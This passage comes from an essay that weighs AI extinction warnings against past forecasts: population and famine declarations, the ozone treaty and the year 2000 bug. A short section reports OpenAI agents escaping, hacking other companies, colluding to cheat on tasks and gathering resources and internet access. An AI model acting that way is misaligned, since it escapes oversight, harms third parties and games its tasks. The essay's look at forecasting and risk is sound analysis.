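| The leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June | It took until October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | More like 0 to 2 months |
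| AI agents for everyday errands appear but few people use them | Correct |
| Coding agents sometimes save hours or days of work | Fairly accurate |
| No more unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 | Doubtful, after an episode known as "MechaHitler" |

Overall, the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the speed in the scenario. Counting every prediction equally gives 75 percent, but the graders averaged differently to keep the 7 predictions about computing power, out of 15, from dominating. On METR's measure, the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, progress matched the group's model but was a third slower than in a graph that the group had published with an error in it.

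If progress had continued at 65 percent of the scenario's speed, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It then moved its forecasts earlier three times by November. The group deserves credit for publishing its misses, but forecasts that can move by a year or more in nine months are not very firm.

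Kokotajlo had a good record before *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", as close to "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed, though Alexander, who wrote that description, is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors. Others who worked on the *AI 2027* timeline disagreed with it from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

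Yudkowsky has also had successes. In 2021 he gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave about 8 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* counts the bet as his win. A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now favor Yudkowsky two to one on this kind of question, a far bigger change than a decade without catastrophe makes to trust in someone who forecast a 10 percent chance of one. But the two men disagreed about how fast AI would improve, and Christiano also fears an AI takeover.

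Other forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* gives a D-minus to the prediction that in 2022 an AI would regularly fool ordinary people in ten-minute conversations.

Sceptics have also made predictions that failed. Alexander reviewed Pinker's past statements and found him doubting further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 debate, Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail at sums such as two trophies plus one, but the next generation could do them. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander chose his examples to win an argument, but Pinker did get them wrong.

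Forecasts of harm are harder to grade because they tend to be vague. *AI 2027* expected that by late 2025 the best model would be a good hacker. In February 2026 the forecasters judged that AI was already very good at helping human hackers, but they were unsure how well it could hack alone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists events that soon answered this question. Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, OpenAI's agents began escaping in May, and by July they were attacking other companies. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien also report that the agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access.

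The agents' gathering of resources matters most for the extinction argument because the theory of instrumental convergence predicts it. This is a successful prediction for the people who expected it, but the agents were caught and nobody died.

These results are mostly evidence about whether AI is becoming as capable as the warners predicted. Those predictions have done well, though some were a few years early or late. The results provide less evidence about what goals AI will have, and almost none about whether it could kill every person on Earth.

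More forecasts will come due soon. Elon Musk predicted artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* calls this the most aggressive public claim. The year in Shlegeris's forecast ends in November 2027, and the AI Futures Project predicts a superhuman researcher by December 2027.

*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposes that the community of people worried about AI stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today". Valentine compares the way people talk about the threat to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. AI has changed a lot since June 2025, so in one sense the condition has already failed. But Valentine was worried about the talk, and in 2028 people could still be saying that superintelligence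 is just around the corner, as they were in 2025. Valentine admitted to not knowing exactly how to define "basically like it does today", and it would be better to settle that before 2028.

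## Expert declarations on population and on AI

People who worry about AI often point to warnings signed by hundreds of scientists. These are harder to dismiss than a forecast by one person, who can easily be wrong, as Yudkowsky was about 2020. But scientists also signed warnings about population in the 1970s, and one of those warnings mentioned extinction.

### What scientists signed about population

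On 11 May 1971, six scientists handed the United Nations Secretary-General, U Thant, a message signed by 2,200 scientists from 23 countries. Historians usually call the message the Menton statement, after the French town where the drafters met. The UNESCO Courier published the full text in *To our 3½ billion neighbours on planet Earth* (1971). The statement described pollution, dwindling resources, overcrowding, hunger and war as one connected danger that raised "the possibility of the extinction, or virtual extinction, of human life on Earth".

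The declaration was an extinction warning, though a cautious one without a date. On famine, the signatories said only that the threat was "still with us" and allowed that humanity might "confound our fears once again". They cited a projection of 6.5 billion people by 2000, close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion.

Most of the signatories were biologists or environmental scientists. They included Ehrlich, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the explorer Thor Heyerdahl. The four Nobel laureates the magazine named had all won the prize for physiology or medicine. At least one signatory, the French agronomist René Dumont, knew a great deal about farming in poor countries. According to the International Science Council, Alfred Hassler of the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a peace group, organised the Menton meeting with the Vietnamese Buddhists Thich Nhat Hanh and Chan Khong and other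 intellectuals and scientists.

The signatories wrote that they did "not speak to the feasibility of particular solutions", but they called for a moratorium on inessential inventions with unpredictable effects, including new plastics, untested pesticides and large nuclear power projects. They also called for an end to war, lower consumption by the rich, and programmes to curb population growth without violating civil rights.

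The US National Academy of Sciences published a calmer study that year, *Rapid Population Growth*. The oceanographer Roger Revelle led the committee, and economists and demographers wrote many of the research papers. Their main concern was economic development, because a poor country with a fast-growing population has to spend more on schools and health care for children, which leaves less to invest in economic growth. *Rapid Population Growth* recommended lower birth rates but did not forecast mass starvation. The economist Allen Kelley later complained that its summary was gloomier than the research behind it.

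*A Blueprint for Survival*, published in the British magazine *The Ecologist* in January 1972, warned that if trends continued, society would inevitably break down, "possibly by the end of the century, certainly within the lifetimes of our children". More than thirty scientists, including the biologist Julian Huxley and the immunologist Peter Medawar, endorsed its principles, though not every detail. The century ended without a breakdown, but the later deadline has not yet passed, since children born in 1972 are now in their fifties.

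Twenty years later, the physicist Henry Kendall wrote the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (1992) for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group. About 1,700 scientists signed it, including most of the living Nobel laureates in the sciences. They warned that "no more than one or a few decades" remained to avert the dangers, and cited a United Nations estimate that world population might reach 14 billion. It is now projected to peak at just over 10 billion. In 1993, 58 national academies of science met in New Delhi and called for zero population growth within the lifetime of their children. Growth is now projected to stop when a child born that year would be about 90.

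### The economists who disagreed

The best-informed dissent came from people who studied farming. The Danish economist Ester Boserup had argued in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965) that the number of people determines how intensively they farm, reversing Malthus's view that the food supply limits the number of people. Suppose a family needs two hectares of crops a year and rests each field for 20 years after a harvest so that the soil can recover, which takes 42 hectares altogether. If more people move in, the family can rest each field for only one year and manage with 4 hectares, as long as it does more weeding, ploughing and manuring. The same land then supports about ten times as many people.

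Boserup was explaining changes that had taken centuries, so her theory couldn't predict whether India could feed itself by 1975. Theodore Schultz, an agricultural economist at the University of Chicago, came closer to predicting what would happen. In *Transforming Traditional Agriculture* (1964), he argued that poor farmers already made good use of what they had and would adopt better seeds and fertiliser if it was profitable. That is roughly what happened in India and Pakistan. Schultz also wrote a paper on food for the National Academy's study. Colin Clark, who ran an agricultural economics institute at Oxford, thought the Earth could feed tens of billions.

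Simon joined the public argument late, attacking "false bad news" in *Science* in 1980, after the decade of Ehrlich's predicted famines had ended. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, had criticised *A Blueprint for Survival* within days of its publication, under the headline "The Case Against Hysteria". In 1993 the African Academy of Sciences refused to sign the New Delhi statement, arguing that people were an important resource for Africa's development.

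Nobody seems to have surveyed demographers or agricultural economists in the early 1970s about the likelihood of mass famine. The declarations therefore show how many scientists signed, but not how many disagreed or never saw the text. Signatures can also be a poor guide to what people believe. In 1992 another group of scientists issued the Heidelberg Appeal, which attacked an "irrational ideology" opposed to scientific and industrial progress. Dozens of Nobel laureates signed both the appeal and Kendall's warning.

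### What people have signed about AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* quotes it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date or explanation. Yudkowsky signed it, but someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 could also sign it.

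The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangerous technologies, organised a more demanding statement in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. It listed extinction last among its concerns, after unemployment and the loss of freedom and control. More than 800 people had signed by its release, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The total later passed 50,000. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Such a broad list is some evidence of public opinion, but most of the signatories had no special knowledge of AI.

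By early August, 1,324 employees of AI companies had signed the third declaration, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to Willison (2026). It warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI research. It did not call for an immediate slowdown or mention extinction.

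Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks the omission was deliberate and wise. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he argues that the vague wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Soares objected that the letter was "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapsing, nobody would start by saying it could create "dramatically better commutes".

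Signatories disagreed widely in the comments they added. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, on the day of its release. One Anthropic employee called building smarter-than-human machines without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Another did not think the current pace was dangerous. A data scientist at Meta expected AI to turn out well but thought the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously.

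| Declaration | Signatories | The danger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menton statement, 1971 | 2,200 scientists | Possible extinction "or virtual extinction" | None |
| *A Blueprint for Survival*, 1972 | More than 30 scientists | Society breaks down | Possibly 2000, certainly within their children's lifetimes |
| *World Scientists' Warning*, 1992 | About 1,700 scientists | Humanity's prospects shrink "immeasurably" | "One or a few decades" left to act |
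| New Delhi statement, 1993 | 58 academies | Population growth makes other problems much harder to solve | Zero growth within their children's lifetimes |
| One-sentence AI statement, 2023 | Hundreds of researchers, executives and others | Extinction | None |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | More than 50,000 people | Several, including possible extinction | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,324 AI company employees | AI outruns human control | None |

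The AI declarations are less specific than most of the earlier ones. A critic in 2001 could point out that society had not broken down by the end of the century, but the 2023 sentence gives no date by which it could be proved wrong, which makes it safer to sign and less informative.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

AI has been the subject of many more surveys than population was, and surveys can count the people who disagree. The best-known series is by the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and 2,778 (about 14 percent) answered. It asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent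 and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

The question combines extinction with a permanent loss of control over humanity's future. People could survive the second outcome, so a 5 percent answer is not necessarily a 5 percent chance of extinction. The wording also affected the answers. Another group of respondents estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause either outcome, and their median was 10 percent. That number should not be higher than the first, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. Many respondents had evidently not worked out a careful estimate.

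Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the results exaggerate the field's concern. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has defended their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team paid respondents and gave few hints about the subject in the invitations, to avoid attracting mainly people who were already worried. These steps reduce bias in who opens the survey, but not the bias that arises when sceptics like Dietterich leave after reading the questions.

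About half of those who answered put the risk at 5 percent or more, so even if everyone who didn't answer would have said zero, about 7 percent of the researchers invited would still put it that high. That would be a small minority, but the field has many thousands of members.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, overstates how much experts agree. It describes a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, citing the one-sentence statement and the 38 percent of survey respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The other 62 percent gave it less than 10 percent. Many researchers take the danger seriously, but they are far from agreeing on how likely it is.

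A University College London survey of 4,260 researchers seemed to find much less concern. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought they were about equal and only 9 percent saw more risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that few respondents named extinction when asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?"

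The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher may worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, and still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The London team also did its fieldwork in summer 2024, before companies released the first reasoning models, so its results are fairly old.

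Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. However, respondents could favour a slowdown because of lost jobs or cyberattacks rather than extinction, and the older surveys did not ask the same question.

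"Catastrophic" can also mean much less than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual, but only five if people took practical precautions. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in losses, which is about what Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005.

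Another panel's forecasts were easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts what share of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had developed rapidly. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. A discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that it changed the wording after critics objected.

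### Specialists and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, usually on questions about politics and economics that resolve within a year or so. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. There were 169 forecasters in all, according to Karger's 2023 report, *Forecasting existential risks*. They estimated various risks, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

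In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the organisers asked separately about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, and about lesser catastrophes. The AI specialists' median chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' median. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the specialists' median was 12 percent and the superforecasters' was about 2 percent. Individual extinction estimates varied even more, with the middle 90 percent running from about one in a million to 37 percent, leaving out the few people who said zero.

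*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. The specialists may also have been atypical of their field. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger, and people who already fear extinction are more likely to choose to study it.

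The table shows how much the answer depends on who gives it.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |
| The audience before a public debate at Harvard | Extinction or disempowerment, if AI develops "unimpeded" | Between 40% and 60% |
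| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI and extinction, which probably explains much of its pessimism. The last row comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), in which models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Ninety percent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models were trained on much of the same human writing.

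In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. The specialists and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both had badly underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 percent. The superforecasters had given a 9 percent chance that AI would reach the level it did on a standard test of mathematics problems, and the specialists had given 21 percent.

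The specialists were therefore less wrong about the speed of AI progress, which is a reason to trust them more on that subject. It is a weaker reason to trust them on extinction, because the institute found no clear link between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and how much they feared extinction in the long term. Still, some superforecasters may have thought extinction unlikely partly because they expected AI to improve slowly, and they now have a reason to raise their estimates.

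Landau-Taylor, in Palladium, rejects this approach. He argues that researchers' predictions, however many, are no evidence of when superhuman AI will arrive, and he cites Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock as arguing that such predictions "are not informative". Their paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), argues nearly the opposite. It discusses the objection that long-range forecasts soon become no better than chance, and calls it "far from lethal". Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect accuracy to fall with time but to stay above chance for forecasts as far ahead as 2040. One of their worked examples is an AI catastrophe by 2070.

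Most of the paper is about how to improve such forecasts. In one method, reciprocal scoring, two teams of skilled forecasters each predict the other's median answer, so they learn within days how well they did instead of waiting until 2070. Another method is to look for early events that would change people's minds. In an invented example, forecasters put the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 at 45 percent if they learn that AI has become good at software engineering by 2030, and at 10 percent otherwise. Asking about a baseball championship would not help, because either result would leave the estimate at 15 percent.

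Landau-Taylor could have made a narrower argument from the same paper. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock admit that nobody knows how quickly accuracy fades, and that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. A survey that collects researchers' guesses without rewarding accuracy or including early questions to check them against has none of the safeguards they propose. Lawfare more accurately describes the paper as an attempt to improve a kind of forecasting that is very difficult and may sometimes be impossible.

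### Whether the signatories knew what mattered

Famine in the 1970s depended mainly on how fast farmers could raise their yields, which few of the Menton signatories had studied. Biologists knew that animal populations can outgrow their food, but humans, unlike other animals, can breed better wheat. People who had studied crop yields, such as Schultz, were generally more hopeful.

Knowledge of farming was not enough to make a forecast accurate, though. Dumont had co-written a book warning of famine, and the plant pathologist William Paddock had co-written another, *Famine 1975!* Even Borlaug thought his wheat had provided only temporary relief.

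AI researchers work more directly on the cause of the danger they warn about than the Menton signatories did. They build the systems, and if anyone knows how fast AI is improving or what training does to a model's goals, they do. But they have no special knowledge of whether an AI could start an uncontrollable pandemic, or how governments and armies would respond. Hearing from virologists, engineers who run power grids, and military planners would help with those questions. Recruiters and salespeople also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and their signatures show concern inside the companies but add no technical knowledge.

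Dissent is easier to see in the AI case. LeCun and Dietterich have objected publicly, and thousands of researchers in the surveys put the risk low. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Andrew Trask counted 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, about 4 percent of their staff. Anthropic had the highest share, at 9.8 percent, and Google DeepMind the lowest, at 1.9 percent. Many of the rest may not have seen the letter on its first day, so their silence is weak evidence of disagreement.

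### What insiders stand to gain

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) thinks that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on its dangers. He believes that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he thinks alarm can help sell AI, since a product that might destroy civilisation must be very powerful. He also thinks alarm distracts from fraud, deepfakes and other harms that need laws now.

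In a longer essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball adds that technology companies have spent years presenting their founders as geniuses whose work nobody else can understand, and have come to believe it themselves. Journalists, in Ball's view, then assume that the people who make the technology must know best.

Ball's best evidence is that when CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI agents that had hacked other companies, which anyone could read about in the news. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who, like Newport, blames that incident on OpenAI's poor security. If insiders know something frightening that the public doesn't, they should say what it is. Ball also complains that Hubinger's 10 percent seems "plucked out of thin air". It is fair to ask for the reasoning, but people have to estimate the chance of unprecedented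 events somehow, and Ball's own confidence that extinction is a fantasy also implies an estimate.

The usual reply is that some insiders warn against their own interests. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies and accused it of "gambling with our lives", which is hard to explain as marketing. Of the first 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 did so anonymously, so they could not have gained fame from it. One anonymous signatory at Anthropic complained that many people outside the leading AI companies "still think the capabilities might be marketing".

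This reply works better for people who resign than for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, but an agreement that slowed everyone would hurt them much less than slowing down alone, and it might protect their lead over smaller rivals. One OpenAI employee who signed called it "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because they firmly oppose regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. But OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to worry. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company paused its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

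The population scientists had less money at stake, although Ehrlich had a bestseller and the Menton signatories asked for research on the scale of the atomic bomb project. Their critics had interests and loyalties too. Clark, for example, was a Catholic who served on the Pope's commission on birth control. Knowing about these interests would not have helped a reader in 1971 estimate how much wheat India could grow.

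Commercial motives also cannot explain all of the concern about AI. The AI Impacts survey went to published researchers, many of them at universities with no AI product to sell, and the median answer was 5 percent. Academics may have other reasons to exaggerate, such as attracting grants, but they gain little from making Anthropic's models sound powerful.

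## Ozone depletion, the year 2000 bug and averted disasters

A warning may also fail to come true because people acted on it, which makes it a self-defeating warning. Suppose an engineer tells a town that its bridge is cracked, and the town repairs it. The bridge then stands for fifty years, and people who never saw the cracks may decide that the engineer was an alarmist. Defenders of the AI warnings suspect that their critics' lists of failed forecasts include self-defeating warnings.

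A forecaster who can always say that a predicted disaster was averted because people acted on the warning can never be proved wrong. A bad engineer who warns that a sound bridge will fall could use the same defense, claiming to be right if it falls and crediting the repairs if it stands.

How much a quiet outcome reveals depends on how good the remedy was. Say a reader thinks a warning is equally likely to be a false alarm or a real one, meaning that disaster is certain unless people act. People act, and nothing happens. If the remedy always works, the reader has learned nothing, because things would have stayed quiet either way. If it works only half the time, belief in the warning should fall from 50 percent to a third. To learn more than this, the reader needs other evidence, and three tests help:

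- **Mechanism:** did anyone observe the process that was supposed to cause the disaster? Inspectors might have photographed the cracks.
- **Response:** did people act because of the warning? The town might have been replacing all its old bridges anyway.
- **Comparison:** is there evidence of what would have happened otherwise? An identical bridge upstream might have gone unrepaired and collapsed.

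### The ozone layer

Ozone, a form of oxygen found mostly high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Two other scientists had recently found that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades.

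Molina and Rowland told reporters that a 10 percent loss of ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). They also warned of crop damage and changes in climate, but not of extinction.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, in September 1987, when the mechanism of ozone depletion was still unproven. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). British scientists had reported in 1985 that spring ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 percent lower than in the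 1960s. But no model had predicted this "ozone hole", and most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes.

MIT News' *Study* gives a different account, in which expeditions in 1986 quickly confirmed that CFCs were to blame and this led to the treaty. Benedick's version is probably closer to what the negotiators knew. A scientist on the 1987 research flights said in Scientific American's *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb* that governments signed without being certain what caused the hole. The flights, which were under way in the month of the signing, provided the pivotal evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and much of Asia.

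Ozone therefore passes the mechanism test, but only with evidence that became available after countries agreed to the treaty in 1987. Anyone who had required proof first would have rejected the treaty.

The delay also shows why a period without visible damage can be misleading. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone, and then the hole appeared, much as the patient in Alexander's story was fine until the last dose. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* calculated that the damage began much earlier. In its simulations, the decline in the upper stratosphere between 1950 and 1964 was already about 11 times as large as natural variation.

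After Molina and Rowland called for a boycott of CFC sprays, SC Johnson switched to other propellants and advertised the change. Competitors followed, and the United States banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. Most of Europe kept using them. Andersen and colleagues point out that European manufacturers said at home that no alternatives were available while selling CFC-free sprays in America. The manufacturers had the technology in both markets, so the difference came from pressure by customers and regulators.

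Molina and Rowland had not foreseen the ozone hole, whose discovery helped get the treaty signed. But without their theory, scientists would have had much less reason to suspect CFCs of causing it.

Atmospheric scientists have simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol. Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, ran a model twice with the real weather up to 2013, once with the measured amounts of ozone-destroying chemicals and once assuming that production had kept growing by 3 percent a year after 1987. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, used a different model and continued 3 percent growth much further into the future. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* compared similar calculations with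 ultraviolet readings at ground level.

In the table, 100 Dobson units is enough ozone to form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. Scientists call an area with less than 220 units an ozone hole.

| Measure | With the treaty | Without it, in the models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ozone over the Arctic, March 2011 | About 230 Dobson units | Below 120 | Chipperfield and colleagues |
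| Largest extent of the Antarctic hole | 25 million square kilometres in 2008 | More than 37 million in 2013 | Chipperfield and colleagues |
| Ozone lost over northern middle latitudes by 2013 | About 4% | About 15% | Chipperfield and colleagues |
| Strongest daily ultraviolet at middle latitudes since the early 1990s | Roughly constant | Up about 20% | *Success of Montreal Protocol* |
| Ozone lost worldwide by 2065, compared with 1980 | None expected outside the Antarctic | 67% | Newman and colleagues |

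The figures for 2013 are more reliable than those for 2065. At 3 percent growth a year, production roughly doubles in the 26 years from 1987 to 2013 but grows tenfold in the 78 years to 2065. Chipperfield and colleagues think it quite unlikely that governments would have allowed this growth until the middle of the century as the damage became obvious. The 67 percent figure therefore describes what would have happened if nobody had ever acted. Without the Montreal Protocol, there would probably have been a later treaty and a smaller disaster.

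Steady ultraviolet readings alone don't show that CFCs were harmful, since the readings would also have stayed steady if CFCs were harmless. But when Chipperfield's team put the real chemicals into the model, it reproduced the ozone that satellites measured, including the losses. MIT News describes a further check, in which researchers simulated how ozone would recover, by month and altitude, if only the harmful chemicals declined, then looked for that pattern in satellite data from 2005 onwards. By 2018 they could say with 95 percent confidence that the recovery was mainly due to the cuts in those chemicals, rather than to weather or greenhouse gases.

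The recovery is slow and uneven. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. The US agency NOAA (2026) attributes this year's large hole to unusual winds around Antarctica, and reports that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

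Those dates may slip. The treaty exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, assuming that only 0.5 percent would escape. A study published in April estimated that about 3.6 percent escapes and that this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by around seven years (Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026)). Even so, ozone passes all three tests and is a clear example of a disaster that people averted.

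### The year 2000 bug

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers often stored years as two digits. In 1999 a program could work out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99, which gives 34. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. The same fault could affect pension payments, loan interest and anything else calculated from dates on either side of the end of the century.

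Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, publicised the problem in a 1993 magazine article called "Doomsday 2000". Programmers had to search through millions of lines of old code, then either store all four digits of the year or tell the program to treat low numbers such as 05 as years in the new century. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, and a common estimate of worldwide spending was $300 billion to $600 billion. Some of that money replaced systems that companies would have had to replace soon anyway.

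People could test for the year 2000 bug by setting a computer's clock forward, so they didn't need a theory to believe in it. When General Motors did this with factory robots, the robots froze. Shops encountered the bug early, when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. A Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers in 1997 because these cards kept crashing them. In June 1999 a test of emergency systems in Los Angeles spilled millions of gallons of sewage into a park.

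Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some equipment for monitoring Japanese nuclear plants failed, and the United States lost the use of some spy satellites for a few hours, apparently because of a faulty repair. The most serious case came to light months later in Sheffield, England. A hospital computer had been miscalculating the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them had received wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome.

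These failures show that the bug was real and could hurt people. They don't show that spending $300 billion on it was sensible, and the comparison test is awkward for those who gave the warnings. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States or Britain, and they had few problems, although the US State Department had been worried enough to let non-essential embassy staff leave Russia and three of its neighbours. Many American schools and more than a million small businesses had also done little. The economist John Quiggin later argued from such cases that much of the work was unnecessary, and that many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

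Defenders of the spending reply that even the unprepared had some protection. Microsoft, IBM and other suppliers sold the same corrected software everywhere, so a firm in Milan could benefit from repairs that American customers had demanded. Countries that started late could copy methods others had already tested. They also depended less on computers, and a clerk could correct a wrong bill by hand.

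The year 2000 repairs probably averted a great deal of financial confusion, but there is no good evidence that they averted a collapse of society. Large banks, insurers and pension funds had the fault throughout their old programs, and letting them all fail in the same week would have been reckless. The forecasts of long power cuts and crashing aircraft were much weaker. They assumed that chips inside machinery would fail in large numbers, but most such chips never used the year. If the chips had been as dangerous as people feared, there should have been power cuts in at least some of the places that had barely checked them.

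### Whether Ehrlich averted the famines

Ehrlich's admirers claim that his warning helped to prevent the famines he predicted. The dates are against them.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
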